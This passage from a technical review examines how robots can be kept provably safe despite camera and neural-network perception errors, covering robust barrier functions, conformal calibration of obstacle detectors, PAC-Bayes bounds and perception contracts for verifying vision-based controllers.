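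*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) based its error bound on the uncertainty that the robot's localization software reported at each moment. The paper tested safety filters on a tracked robot that could fall off the edge of a raised concrete platform. A filter with fixed safety margins braked early and strayed further from its path. A filter whose margins depended on h but not on the current uncertainty became unsafe. The proposed filter searches for suitable margins at every control step, which takes about 13 ms. Its safety still depends on the localization software reporting uncertainty correctly.

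Very large errors are a problem for every filter of this kind. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) sorts existing filters into two groups. Some evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract a margin, as the measurement-robust barrier function does. These tend to permit collisions as the error grows, and a valid measurement-robust function may then be impossible to find. Others look for one command that is safe for every state compatible with the estimate. If a chair appears straight ahead but may be slightly to the left or right, no single swerve is safe in both cases, so the robot fails to commit to a way around it.

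Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that assumes the worst case for the robot's own drift but calculates the command's effect only at the estimated state. After choosing a command, the filter can check whether the proof covers it. They also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the formal guarantee. They ran this learned version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which crossed an obstacle field despite position errors that had caused a collision under a standard filter.

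### Planning from images for nonlinear robots

The theorem for measurement-robust barrier functions assumes that a single measurement determines the entire state. One camera image can show where a robot is but not how fast it is moving. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) avoids this assumption. Its network estimates only what an image can show, such as position and heading. An observer then estimates the speed by combining the network's estimates over time with the equations of motion.

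The method rests on contraction theory, which studies systems whose trajectories converge at an exponential rate. The controller pulls the robot towards its planned path, and the observer pulls the estimate towards the true state. Perception errors and disturbances push them apart again. If c is the robot's distance from the plan and o the distance between estimate and truth, then in simplified form

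o′ ≤ −λ_o·o + (effect of perception error and disturbance)

c′ ≤ −λ_c·c + K·o + (effect of disturbance),

where the dash marks the rate of change and K measures how much a wrong estimate misleads the controller. Solving these inequalities gives a tube around the planned path that the robot can't leave. For the simulated car in the paper, λ_c is 2.5 and K is 3.28, so a lasting estimation error of one unit adds at most about 1.3 units of tracking error, in the weighted distances that the method uses.

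The planner builds a path from short random segments. It keeps a segment only if the tube around it is free of obstacles and lies in the trusted domain, where the controller and observer work and training data cover the positions. Chou and colleagues offer three bounds on the perception error. The simplest is one number for the entire domain, but a single spike in the error can inflate it. The second adds a slope times the distance to the nearest training point, so it grows with the width of the tube. The third, which suits wide tubes better, adds a fixed buffer to the worst training error inside the tube.

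They compared the planner with two simpler versions, and counted the runs in which the robot or its estimate left the computed tube.

| Simulated robot | Runs | Full method | Without the trusted domain | Assuming perfect state knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 150 | 0 | 90 (robot), 101 (estimate) | 60 (robot) |
| Quadrotor | 150 | 0 | 61 (robot), 76 (estimate) | 142 (robot) |
| Robot arm | 100 | 0 | 0 (robot), 44 (estimate) | not tested |

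Some of the runs that left the tube ended in a crash. In a typical case, the plan led out of the area covered by training images, the network's error rose, and the observer's estimate and then the robot went off course. The arm had to determine the orientation of an object in its gripper to within 0.1 radians. It succeeded in all 100 runs when it planned movements that gave the camera a better view, and in 7 of 100 when it held still.

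All images came from a simulator, and the network trained on noise-free images. Planning took an average of 2.5 minutes for the car and 6 minutes for the quadrotor. The guarantee for the whole system is probabilistic because the constants in the bounds are statistical estimates, and their stated confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

### A missed obstacle is not a small error

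In the main experiments of all three approaches, the network estimates the state of the robot or of something it holds, and never has to detect obstacles. In the work of Dean, Matni and colleagues, the robot follows a reference path. The Segway's safe set concerns its balance, and Chou and colleagues give the planner the obstacle positions in advance.

The mathematics suits a slightly wrong position better than a missed chair. Suppose the corridor robot's network correctly places a chair at 2 m, then misses it after the robot has moved 0.1 m, so that the next object it reports is a wall 8 m behind the chair. The error has jumped by 8 m over 0.1 m of travel, so the slope S is at least 80. The controller would then need a Φ below 1/80, so a perception error of one metre could shift the robot by no more than 1.25 cm, and the controller would make almost no use of its camera. If sampling misses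 the jump, the estimate of S stays small and the proof appears to succeed.

Measurement-robust methods turn a bounded estimation error into a margin. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) points out that when a network compresses images into an internal representation, the states it can't distinguish may be far apart, and better sensing does not separate them. The same reasoning applies to a detector that gives identical outputs for a corridor with a chair and one without.

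Nobody can check smoothness for real images in general. A few centimetres of movement can bring the sun into the lens, and the image also depends on things outside the robot's state. Dean, Matni and colleagues say their results also cover disturbances that change the perception map's output only moderately, such as random pixel noise or small occlusions. They concede that one of their perception methods, which matches visual features with stored images, may violate the assumption when matching fails, although they observed no such failure with the robust controller.

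Verifying a bound on the perception error takes many images, even if the error is smooth. Covering a neighbourhood of radius r at a spacing of r/10 takes about 1,000 samples per training point for three state variables and a million for six.

The bound is local, which partly answers these objections. It holds only near the training data, so the controller or planner has to keep the robot there. Designers can also use the theory to find where they need more data. Dean, Taylor and colleagues calculate the largest error allowable at each state, and from that how many training images are needed nearby. They assume an error of at most B + σ/√n, where B is a part that more data do not remove, σ reflects the noise in the labels, and n is the number of nearby training images.

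For the robot with directly commanded speed, the error at a true distance D from the chair can be at most (D − 0.5)/2 if the filter is never to make the robot back away. The margin is divided by two because the network may underestimate the distance by the full error, and the filter then subtracts the same amount again. With B = 0.1 m and σ = 1 m, the designer needs 3 images near a position 2 m from the chair, 45 at 1 m and more than 400 at 0.8 m. At 0.7 m or less, no number of images is enough. She should therefore collect most of her data close to obstacles, where a uniform sample would have too few images.

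This is a good answer for a robot that estimates its own position along a fixed route in surroundings that hardly change. It is much weaker for the unexpected chair. The robot may have thousands of training images from this exact spot in the corridor, none showing a chair, so a new image taken there is not necessarily similar to them. The designer can add the obstacles' positions to the variables that the data must cover, as Chou and colleagues do for their car, but in their example each of five known obstacles could shift only within a range of one metre.

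Dean, Matni and colleagues name further difficulties. A new controller designed from the data changes the images the robot will see. Typical error bounds from learning theory contain constants that nobody can measure in practice. The proof also depends on the worst error rather than the average, and resampling the existing data does not reliably estimate a maximum. They say that guaranteeing 99.999% reliability would take billions of samples, even with a measure that averages over the worst cases. A designer with a few hundred test runs can only get a bound that holds with a stated, lower probability.

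## Can calibration on sample environments supply the bound?

Calibration can supply a bound on the perception error that holds with a chosen probability, without any assumption about how smoothly the error varies. The engineer runs the network in sample environments where she knows the true positions of the obstacles, measures its error, and sets a margin that would have been large enough in most of them. A statistical theorem then extends the margin to new environments if they come from the same source as the samples. The number of samples limits how small a failure probability she can claim.

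### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to set a margin that covers a new error with a chosen probability. In the split version, the engineer trains the network on one part of her data and keeps the other part, the calibration set, for measuring errors. Each calibration case gets a score, which is higher the worse the network did. For the corridor robot, the score could be how much too far away the network places the chair. The engineer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

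k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as her margin, where ε is the failure probability she accepts and the brackets stand for rounding up.

Suppose she has scores from 19 corridors and accepts ε = 10%. Then k is 18, and the margin is the second-largest score. If nothing sets a new corridor apart from the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it takes one of the top two, so the margin covers it with probability 18/20, or 90%. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which applies the method to the predicted motion of obstacles, notes that the proof relies only on this uniform ranking. The method therefore works for any network and any distribution of errors. Engineers also use such margins in formal verification and to set alarm thresholds.

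The ranking requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this requirement, but a thousand successive images of the same chair are not exchangeable with an image of another chair, because they mostly repeat one error. The requirement also fails if the engineer calibrates in offices and then sends the robot to a hospital with glass doors.

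Nineteen corridors are too few for a 99% guarantee. The formula gives k = 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the margin is infinite and the robot has to treat all space as occupied.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new corridors. If an engineer collected a new set of 19 corridors before each new corridor, her margin would be large enough 90% of the time. In practice she calibrates once and uses the same margin for years. If her 19 corridors happened to be easy, the margin stays too small for as long as she uses it. About 8% of such calibration sets produce a margin that covers less than 80% of new corridors.

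Dixit and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, in which the calibration set has at most a 1% chance of yielding a margin that falls short of the target. That chance equals the probability of at most n − k failures in n independent trials with failure rate ε, so the engineer raises k until it is below 1%. With 400 environments and a target of 85%, she takes the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

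### Closed-loop distribution shift

A robot's own behaviour can break exchangeability. Suppose the engineer lets the corridor robot drive through 400 rooms, measures the network's errors on the images it takes, and then enlarges every detected chair by the resulting margin. The planner now steers around larger chairs, so the robot sees them from different distances and angles, where the network may do worse. The calibration images no longer represent what the robot sees. This is closed-loop distribution shift, a change in what a robot sees caused by its own actions. Calibrating again would change the margin, and therefore the paths, again.

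*Perceive With Confidence* avoids the problem by giving each room a single score that doesn't depend on the robot's path. Dixit and colleagues place the simulated robot at a fixed set of sampled states in the room, run the detector from each, and compute

U = the smallest q for which the predicted boxes, enlarged by q on every side, cover all visible obstacles from every sampled state.

A room's score is the largest perception error at any state sampled in that room. Changing the planner or the margin changes where the robot goes, but not the score. Only the rooms have to be exchangeable, so the images within a room may depend on each other in any way. If the margin is at least as large as a new room's score, the perception error is within the margin at every sampled state, including any the robot visits.

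The score also accounts for the missed chair, which the bounds based on smoothness could not. If the detector draws no box near a chair from even one state, only an enormous q will cover the chair, so the room gets an enormous score. The margin is the 357th of 400 scores, so up to 43 rooms can have scores of any size without affecting it. If complete misses occur in more rooms than that, the margin becomes so large that the robot can hardly move. The detector in these experiments always returns its 15 most likely boxes, which presumably makes complete misses rarer.

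### Intersecting successive predictions

Like Bajcsy and colleagues, Dixit and colleagues use a map whose free space never shrinks. After each image, the robot treats a patch of floor as occupied only if every prediction so far has marked it as occupied. If every enlarged prediction contains the real chair, their intersection contains it too.

Intersecting the enlarged boxes from different images makes the large margin tolerable. Suppose a chair 0.5 m wide stands in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide. Adding 0.73 m to each side of its box makes the box 1.96 m wide, which blocks the corridor. If the network places the chair 0.4 m too far to the left in one image and 0.3 m too far to the right in another, the two enlarged boxes overlap in a strip only 1.26 m wide. Intersecting the boxes doesn't help if the network's boxes are all exactly right, because the enlarged boxes then coincide.

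A guarantee for single images would not justify the intersection, because one wrong image is enough to add the floor under the chair to the free space. If each of 20 images had an 85% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all 20 would be right in only 4% of runs.

With probability at least 1 − ε, calibration thus gives a safety filter the correct map it needs. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a robot with such a filter collides in at most a fraction ε of new rooms, whichever planner it uses.

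### Tests in simulation and on a four-legged robot

The calibration set was 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs from a collection of furniture models. The detector was 3DETR, a pre-trained network that finds objects in depth data. For a target of 85%, calibration gave a margin of 0.75 m, while a baseline that averaged the misdetection rate over rooms and viewpoints gave a margin of only 0.05 m. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot with the larger margin had no collisions, and its misdetection rate stayed below every limit that the team tried, whereas the baseline's exceeded them all.

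The team then changed the planner to put ten times more weight on the remaining distance to the goal. As predicted, this shift raised the share of runs in which the robot mapped part of an obstacle as free, from 54% to 64% for the baseline and from 0% to 2% for the calibrated robot. But the baseline's collision rate fell from 14% to 2%, so worse perception didn't make this robot crash more often.

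In an extended version of the paper, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) also compare the method with a rule of thumb that enlarges boxes more when the detector is less confident. With the rule of thumb, the robot reached its goal in 97% of rooms, compared with 90% for the method, but it mapped occupied space as free in 67% of rooms, compared with 7%, and collided in 3%.

In the hardware tests, a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot with a depth camera crossed a room among chairs that the detector had not seen in training or calibration. The margin was 0.73 m, compared with 0.02 m for the baseline. The last column below gives the exact 95% binomial interval for the share of layouts in which the robot is safe.

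| Average speed | Method | Layouts without a collision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | worst case per room | 27 of 30 | 73% to 98% |
| 0.4 m/s | averaged baseline | 15 of 30 | 31% to 69% |
| 1.5 m/s | worst case per room | 12 of 15 | 52% to 96% |
| 1.5 m/s | averaged baseline | 5 of 15 | 12% to 62% |

The lower end of the first interval is the safety rate at which 27 or more successes in 30 would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which 27 or fewer would have the same probability. At the slower speed the two intervals don't overlap, so the method clearly beat the baseline. It is much less certain that the method reached 85%. Mei and colleagues write that the trials demonstrate that their bound holds on hardware. That claim is too strong, because a robot that is safe in only 75% of layouts would do this well about one time in 27. In the faster runs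 the collision rate was 20%, above the permitted 15%, but three collisions in 15 runs could easily be bad luck.

The baseline had misdetections in all 30 layouts, and the paper reports 93.3% fewer for the calibrated robot, which works out to two layouts. If both figures count layouts, at least one of the three collisions had a cause other than misdetection, such as an error in the robot's estimate of its own position.

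### What the 85% covers

The guarantee gives a failure rate per room, not per hour or per journey. If a company sells a thousand robots, each for a different home, up to 150 of them may be in homes where the map can show occupied space as free. The same error may recur every day in those homes. In the other homes, perception is correct from all sampled viewpoints as long as nothing in the home changes.

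The obstacles must stay still, which Mei and colleagues name as a limitation. The intersection depends on this because someone can move a chair onto floor that the map has already marked as free. With moving obstacles, calibration also has to cover predictions of where they will be. *Safe-Ballbot* computes a separate margin for every future time step and divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. Covering 20 steps jointly with 95% probability allows each step a 0.25% chance of failure and requires at least 399 recorded trajectories.

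The worst case is taken over a finite set of robot states. The conference paper reports 2,000 states, while the extended version reports 400 in its main text and 2,000 in its appendix. The planner builds its paths from these same states, but the camera also takes images between them, and a detector that finds a chair from two neighbouring states can still miss it from a point in between. The margin was 0.71, 0.69 and 0.75 m with 1,050, 1,500 and 2,000 states respectively. These results do not show whether it would settle with more states.

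Only visible obstacles count towards the score, so the planner has to treat hidden floor as unknown. The theorem also assumes that the robot knows its own position. The environment's description can include fixed sensor errors, even those that depend on the viewpoint, but Mei and colleagues concede that errors that change with time are harder to include.

The weakest assumption is that the simulated and real rooms are exchangeable. The team used depth data because they differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do, and the furniture models came from professional designers. But the calibration rooms held one to five chairs, while the real layouts at the slower speed held four to eight. People also arranged the real chairs to form clusters, narrow passages and hidden goals, whereas the simulator placed its chairs at random. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to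 the hardware trials. The trials are useful evidence that the margin tolerates some mismatch, but they don't show how much. A room with a glass table is further from the calibration set than a room with eight chairs.

### The number of environments a stricter target needs

A failure rate of 15% of rooms is far too high for a product. Split conformal prediction gives a finite margin only if ε is at least 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 environments. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest score in the set, and the chance that it falls short of the target is 0.999 to the power of 999, or 37%. To push that chance down to 1%, the engineer needs n large enough that 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.01, which means 4,603 environments. (The same arithmetic applies to failure-free test runs.)

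| Accepted failure rate | Environments for a finite margin | Environments for 99% confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 46,050 |

These are the minimum numbers of rooms, and with them the margin is always the largest score. If the detector overlooks one chair from one viewpoint in one of the 4,603 rooms, that room alone determines the margin, and the robot will probably not move. The engineer needs about 6,600 rooms to discard the single worst one, and more for each further outlier. A stricter target therefore mainly requires a detector that almost never misses an obstacle completely in any room. Calibration can measure whether a detector is this reliable, but it can't make up for one that isn't.

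Sampling thousands of rooms in a simulator takes little more than computing time. Testing 4,603 rooms with 2,000 states each requires 9.2 million detector runs. But the 0.1% then applies only to simulated rooms. In real buildings, someone would have to survey the position of every obstacle in every room and take images from all over the room. Even then, a robot that enters 100 new rooms a day could enter one where its perception is faulty every ten days.

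### Bounds for whole policies

An engineer can also bound the collision rate of the complete robot and skip the perception error. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) do this in *PAC-Bayes Control*, using a theorem from learning theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The engineer first chooses a prior, a probability distribution over policies that she fixes without looking at the sample environments. Training then shifts this distribution towards policies that do well in N sample environments, and the robot draws its policy from the result. In a standard form of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of environments,

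collision rate in new environments ≤ collision rate in the samples + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. If the policies only memorise their training rooms, the distribution has to move a long way, which raises the bound.

With 400 environments, δ = 1% and a KL divergence of 10, the theorem gives a bound of 15% on the failure rate of a robot that never collides in training. Dixit and colleagues chose the same failure rate for their 400 rooms. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 20,000 environments without a collision, even with a sharper form of the theorem.

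Closed-loop distribution shift does not invalidate the bound, because each sample is a complete run of the policy under study. Misdetections that never lead to a collision do not raise it, and the engineer can use all her environments for both training and certification. But the bound applies only to the policies she has trained, so a new planner requires a new calculation. Dixit and colleagues object that such methods need end-to-end training and a good prior. The prior matters a great deal for large networks, since with a KL divergence of 1,000 from the prior and 400 environments, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Their method works with an already trained detector and any safe planner, which suits a company that buys its perception network.

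### Smaller margins

A margin of 0.73 m on each side of a passage 1.8 m wide leaves less than 0.4 m free. The margin is this large partly because the same value must apply to every room, every viewpoint and all sides of every box.

Better predictions reduce the margin directly. Mei and colleagues divided their 400 rooms between retraining the detector and calibrating it. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of the test rooms. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%. A small calibration set increases the margin because of the 99% confidence requirement, which with 100 rooms means using the 94th smallest score instead of the 86th.

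The shape of the prediction also matters. When the chairs stood at random angles, boxes aligned with the walls fitted them badly, and the margin grew to 1.10 m. The team replaced the boxes with a network that estimates the distance from each point in the room to the nearest surface, and calibrated the distance below which a point counts as occupied. The robot then reached its goal much more often (the paper gives both 46% and 40% for the improvement), and its collision rate stayed within the limit.

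Other researchers let the margin vary with position. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, study a follower robot that must keep a leader robot in its camera's view. The follower's perception errors grow towards the edge of the image, where an error is also most likely to make it lose sight of the leader. They sort the states into three groups by distance from the edge, and accept a failure probability of 1% in the most dangerous group, 10% in the middle group and 45% in the least dangerous. Each of 450 calibration runs contributes its worst error in each group it enters, and a barrier function uses the resulting margins.

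In 100 simulated trials the follower kept the leader in view 95 times. It succeeded in 73 trials when it used a single margin from the most dangerous group, often failing because no command could satisfy the barrier condition, and in 23 when it used a single margin from the least dangerous group. The theorem guarantees a success probability of only 44%, because the three failure probabilities add up to 56%. Suganda and Hu explain that the proof treats every excessive error as a failure, although most errors far from the edge do no harm.

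The proof also assumes that the calibration runs and the later runs use the same controller. The final controller contains margins that come from the calibration runs, so those runs can't have used it. This is closed-loop distribution shift again, and here no worst case over viewpoints guards against it.

*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) calibrates the estimated obstacle shapes used by a barrier-function controller. The method fits an ellipse around the measured points of each obstacle and calculates how much the ellipse must grow to contain the true points. With 5,000 calibration samples and a target of 95%, the ellipses became 16% longer along each axis. The simulated robot succeeded in 96.1% of its trials, compared with 90.7% without the enlargement. A second barrier function prevents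 the constraints from ruling out every command. Without that function, the success rate was 94.6%.

The enlargement is modest because the problem is easier, with simulated noise that displaces the measured points but never makes an obstacle go missing. The 95% also applies to each obstacle separately, so with ten obstacles and independent errors, all ten ellipses would be large enough in only 60% of cases.

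Surroundings that change during operation need a different kind of calibration. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses data from places that look like the new one to the robot's camera, so the engineer needs no calibration data from the new place. The method bounds errors in the predicted motion, for example on an icy road, but not errors in obstacle positions. *CoCoNav* (2026), which steers robots through crowds, notes that standard split calibration is not designed to follow errors that change over time, so it adjusts its margins during operation.

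*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) applies the same idea to maps that record what each obstacle is, so that a robot can keep further away from a person than from a sofa. For each obstacle, the robot keeps every label that is close enough to the camera image and uses the largest clearance that any of them requires. A slower, more capable model later supplies the correct label. If the robot's set omitted that label, the threshold for "close enough" loosens. Otherwise, it tightens.

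In 2,195 simulated episodes, this reduced violations of the required clearances from 25.5% to 9.8%, compared with a robot that used geometry alone. Giving every obstacle the same wide clearance reduced violations slightly further, to 8.9%, but the robot reached its targets in only 8.7% of episodes instead of 13.8%. On a real four-legged robot, the most likely label was correct for only 58% of obstacles, while the sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, slightly above the intended 90%.

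The theorem behind the threshold does not assume exchangeability, because the adjustment corrects any lasting excess of errors. With an initial failure level of 10% and an adjustment step of 0.01, the observed error rate must be within 9 percentage points of its target after 1,000 updates and within 1 point after 10,000. Extending this result to safe clearances requires further assumptions, including that the slower model's labels are correct and that the robot reliably detects the obstacles. The result also applies only to the long-run average, so a robot can meet a 90% target over a month even if all its errors happen beside the same staircase.

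## Can the camera and network be replaced by a model that can be verified?

An engineer can replace the camera and network with a simpler function, called a surrogate model, and prove that the robot is safe with it. The proof also holds for the real robot if the surrogate allows for every output the real network might produce. Nobody can yet prove that a surrogate does this for real images, so engineers check it on samples.

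### What a verifier can prove about a network alone

Verification tools for neural networks take a set of inputs and compute bounds on the network's output. The set is usually a small neighbourhood of one image, such as all images in which no pixel's brightness differs by more than 1% from a given picture of a chair in a corridor. If the bounds show that the network places the chair between 1.9 and 2.1 m away in all of them, the proof covers far more images than anyone could test. But when the robot moves 10 cm, many pixels change by much more than 1%, so the proof doesn't cover the camera's new image.

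The engineer would rather check all images of a corridor, but no formula separates them from other arrays of pixel values. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about driving, where it is easy to state that the car must stay in its lane but hard to define a lane through pixel intensities. Enlarging the neighbourhood doesn't help much. Most networks can be fooled by tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, and a larger neighbourhood contains more of these altered images, so the proof fails because of pictures that no camera is likely to take.

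Image size is another obstacle. LaneNet, the lane-detection network that Hsieh and colleagues study, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or nearly 400,000 numbers. The largest images they knew of in a verified control loop were black and white and only 16 by 16 pixels.

A surrogate removes the images from the calculation. In the real loop, the next state is

x′ = f(x, g(h(s(x, e)))),

where the camera s turns the state x and the environment e (lighting, road surface and so on) into an image, the network h turns the image into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics f give the next state. Engineers know f and g. The surrogate M stands in for h and s together and goes straight from the state to an estimate, a set of possible estimates, or a probability for each. What remains has only a few variables, so standard verification methods can handle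 it.

### The taxiing aircraft

Several groups have tried out surrogates on TaxiNet, the simulated taxiing aircraft. From the network's estimates of the offset p from the centreline and the heading error θ, the steering law computes

turn = −(a·p̂ + b·θ̂),

where the hats mark estimates and a and b are fixed positive numbers. If the aircraft is 3 m to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, the law turns it left. As the nose swings left, the second term increasingly cancels the first, so the aircraft approaches the line at a shallow angle.

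The task suits verification because the aircraft's offset from the centerline and its heading angle θ relative to the runway describe its position well enough for steering, and the offset changes at the simple rate v·sin θ, where v is the speed. The only safety requirement is that the aircraft stays on the runway. A surrogate therefore only has to map the true offset and heading to estimates of them, and does not have to account for missed obstacles.

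### A network that produces the images

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer (2022) replaced the camera with an image generator and kept the perception network. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading, plus a few numbers that represent other variation in the image, and produces a plausible view of the runway.

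Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network with only a few inputs. A verifier can divide the range of these inputs into small cells and bound the steering command in each. Reachability analysis can then follow the aircraft from cell to cell. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for every image the generator can produce.

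The proof does not cover images the generator cannot produce. If the generator has never learned to draw a tyre mark across the centreline, the verifier never examines one. Katz and colleagues therefore also estimated statistically how much of the space of plausible images the generator captures. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that verifying generative surrogates at the pixel level in a closed loop scales badly, and that it remains doubtful how well such models represent the real environment. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) object in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that this kind of surrogate is another neural network, whereas they wanted one that a designer or auditor can read.

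### Probabilities from an error table

A much simpler surrogate can be built from an error table, which lists how often the network gives each answer for each true situation. Suppose the aircraft can be left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and the controller uses the network's output to move it one position towards the centre. In test images from the centre, the network reports "centre" 96% of the time and each side 2% of the time. In images from either side, it reports the correct side 90% of the time, the centre 9% and the wrong side 1%. If the aircraft is on one side and the network reports the other, the controller steers it off the taxiway.

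These numbers define a Markov chain, a model in which the next position depends only on the present one and chance. An aircraft that starts in the centre has about a 4% probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps. Programs called probabilistic model checkers do such calculations for far larger models. Li, Yang and colleagues note in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) that Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues have analysed a TaxiNet system with similar probabilistic models.

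The result is a probability of failure for the whole system, which is more useful for a safety argument than a yes or no. But the model has to be small and explicit, so the engineer must reduce continuous positions to a few classes. Each table entry is also based on a limited number of test images. According to Geng and colleagues, researchers have responded by using intervals instead of single probabilities.

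Errors that cluster in time are harder to deal with. The chain draws a fresh error at each step, so an aircraft pushed off centre by one wrong report has only about a 1% chance of leaving the taxiway before it returns to the centre. But if glare lasting several images caused the wrong report, the next report will probably be wrong in the same way, and the aircraft will probably leave the taxiway. The calculated 4% can therefore be much too low even when the error table is exactly right about single images.

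### Perception contracts

A set-valued surrogate maps each state x to a set M(x) of readings that perception may return. The proof must hold for every reading in M(x), so the proof itself uses no probabilities and errors may cluster in any way. Li and colleagues call M a perception contract if it meets two conditions.

- Conformance: in every state and environment under consideration, the real network's output lies in M(x).
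- Correctness: a system whose perception may return any value in M(x) at each step always meets the safety requirement.

Together the two conditions imply that the real system is safe. Making the set M(x) larger makes it easier for the network to conform but harder to prove safety. If M(x) contains every possible reading, for example, any network conforms but almost nothing can be proved.

For example, suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane. Its offset is y, and the network reports ŷ. At each step the controller removes half of the reported offset, so y′ = y − 0.5·ŷ. The vehicle stays within this limit if ŷ lies between 2(y − 1) and 2(y + 1). An engineer might instead require that the offset never grow, a common way to prove that a controller settles down. For a positive offset, ŷ must then lie between 0 and 4y.

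| True offset y | Readings that keep the vehicle in the lane | Readings that keep the offset from growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2 to 2 m | exactly 0 m |
| 0.1 m | −1.8 to 2.2 m | 0 to 0.4 m |
| 0.5 m | −1 to 3 m | 0 to 2 m |
| 1 m | 0 to 4 m | 0 to 4 m |

The middle column shows how much error the controller tolerates. In the centre, the network may be wrong by 2 m in either direction. At the edge, it may underestimate the offset by no more than 1 m, because a larger error would put the estimated position on the wrong side of the centre and the controller would steer the vehicle outwards.

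Suppose the engineer writes the contract M(y) = [y − 0.3, y + 0.3]. Every reading in this set also lies in the middle column's range, so correctness follows for all offsets up to 1 m. She then has to find out whether the network's error ever exceeds 0.3 m. If the network reads −0.2 m at dusk when the true offset is 1 m, it breaks the contract, and the vehicle moves out to 1.1 m.

The same contract fails the requirement in the last column whenever the vehicle is less than 0.3 m from the centre. For instance, at an offset of 0.1 m, the contract permits a reading of −0.2 m, which would increase the offset to 0.2 m. This increase is harmless but violates the requirement.

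### Sets derived from the safety requirement

Hsieh and colleagues construct such sets automatically for a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet. The car drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide, and its controller steers using the estimated offset and heading. They divide offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15° into 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell, linear regression on labelled images gives the network's average reading as a function of the true values, which captures any systematic bias. An optimizer then finds the reading closest to this average that would violate the safety requirement. The distance to that reading, minus a small allowance for the optimizer's inaccuracy, is the radius of the permitted set.

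The set is therefore correct by construction, and only its conformance to the real camera and network remains open. Hsieh and colleagues also used a program-analysis tool to check the controller's C code together with the surrogate. This check matters because code can deviate from the formulas in a proof, for example where a formula divides by a number that may be zero. Computing all the sets took between 4.5 and 22.5 minutes, depending on the number of cells and the test conditions.

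Conformance here is the share of test images in each cell for which the network's reading fell inside the set. The test used at least 300 images per cell, from roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. In the finest division, several cells scored above 90%. With 300 images, the true share may be about 6 percentage points lower than the measured share, at 90% confidence, so a measured 90% supports a claim of only about 84%.

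The scores were close to zero around the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. These tests required that a combined measure of offset and heading error never grow, so the cause is the same as in the last column of the table. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that this measure stay below a fixed limit, the low scores in the centre disappeared. Low scores remained in two corners of the map, where the car is in real danger because it is far to one side and badly aligned.

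Restricting the tests to two-lane roads raised the scores, because the readings varied less. Smaller cells also helped, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of estimated quantities. A second study, of a robot that drives between rows of corn and tobacco, showed the same pattern with a different network and vehicle.

Even a score of 99% would not mean that the car is safe 99% of the time. Hsieh and colleagues warn against this interpretation because their test images are spread evenly over each cell and the chosen environments, while a real car does not spend its time that way. A reading outside the set means that the proof does not cover that step, but it does not necessarily cause an accident.

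### Landing an aircraft and a quadcopter

Lane-keeping involves few variables and a fixed list of environments. Li and colleagues extended the method to two simulated flight systems. In one, an aircraft approaches a runway from 2,300 m away along a 3° slope and estimates its position and orientation from camera images, using both neural networks and classical image processing. In the other, a racing drone with a twelve-dimensional state flies through a series of gates. The task in both was to find the conditions under which the manoeuvre is safe.

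Li and colleagues' algorithm first fits a contract to sampled images, with a centre from ordinary regression and a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the readings. It then checks whether the system stays within the requirement under this contract. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the range of starting states and environments and fits a new contract, repeating until it finds a proof or a counterexample. It is guaranteed to end only if the contracts shrink towards the network's actual readings as the range of environments shrinks, an assumption they support with measurements.

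For both systems, the algorithm found a set of environments in which the contract met the safety requirement. For the aircraft, it also found conditions that can violate the requirement, such as a sun low on the horizon. An operator could respond by forbidding automatic landings into a low sun.

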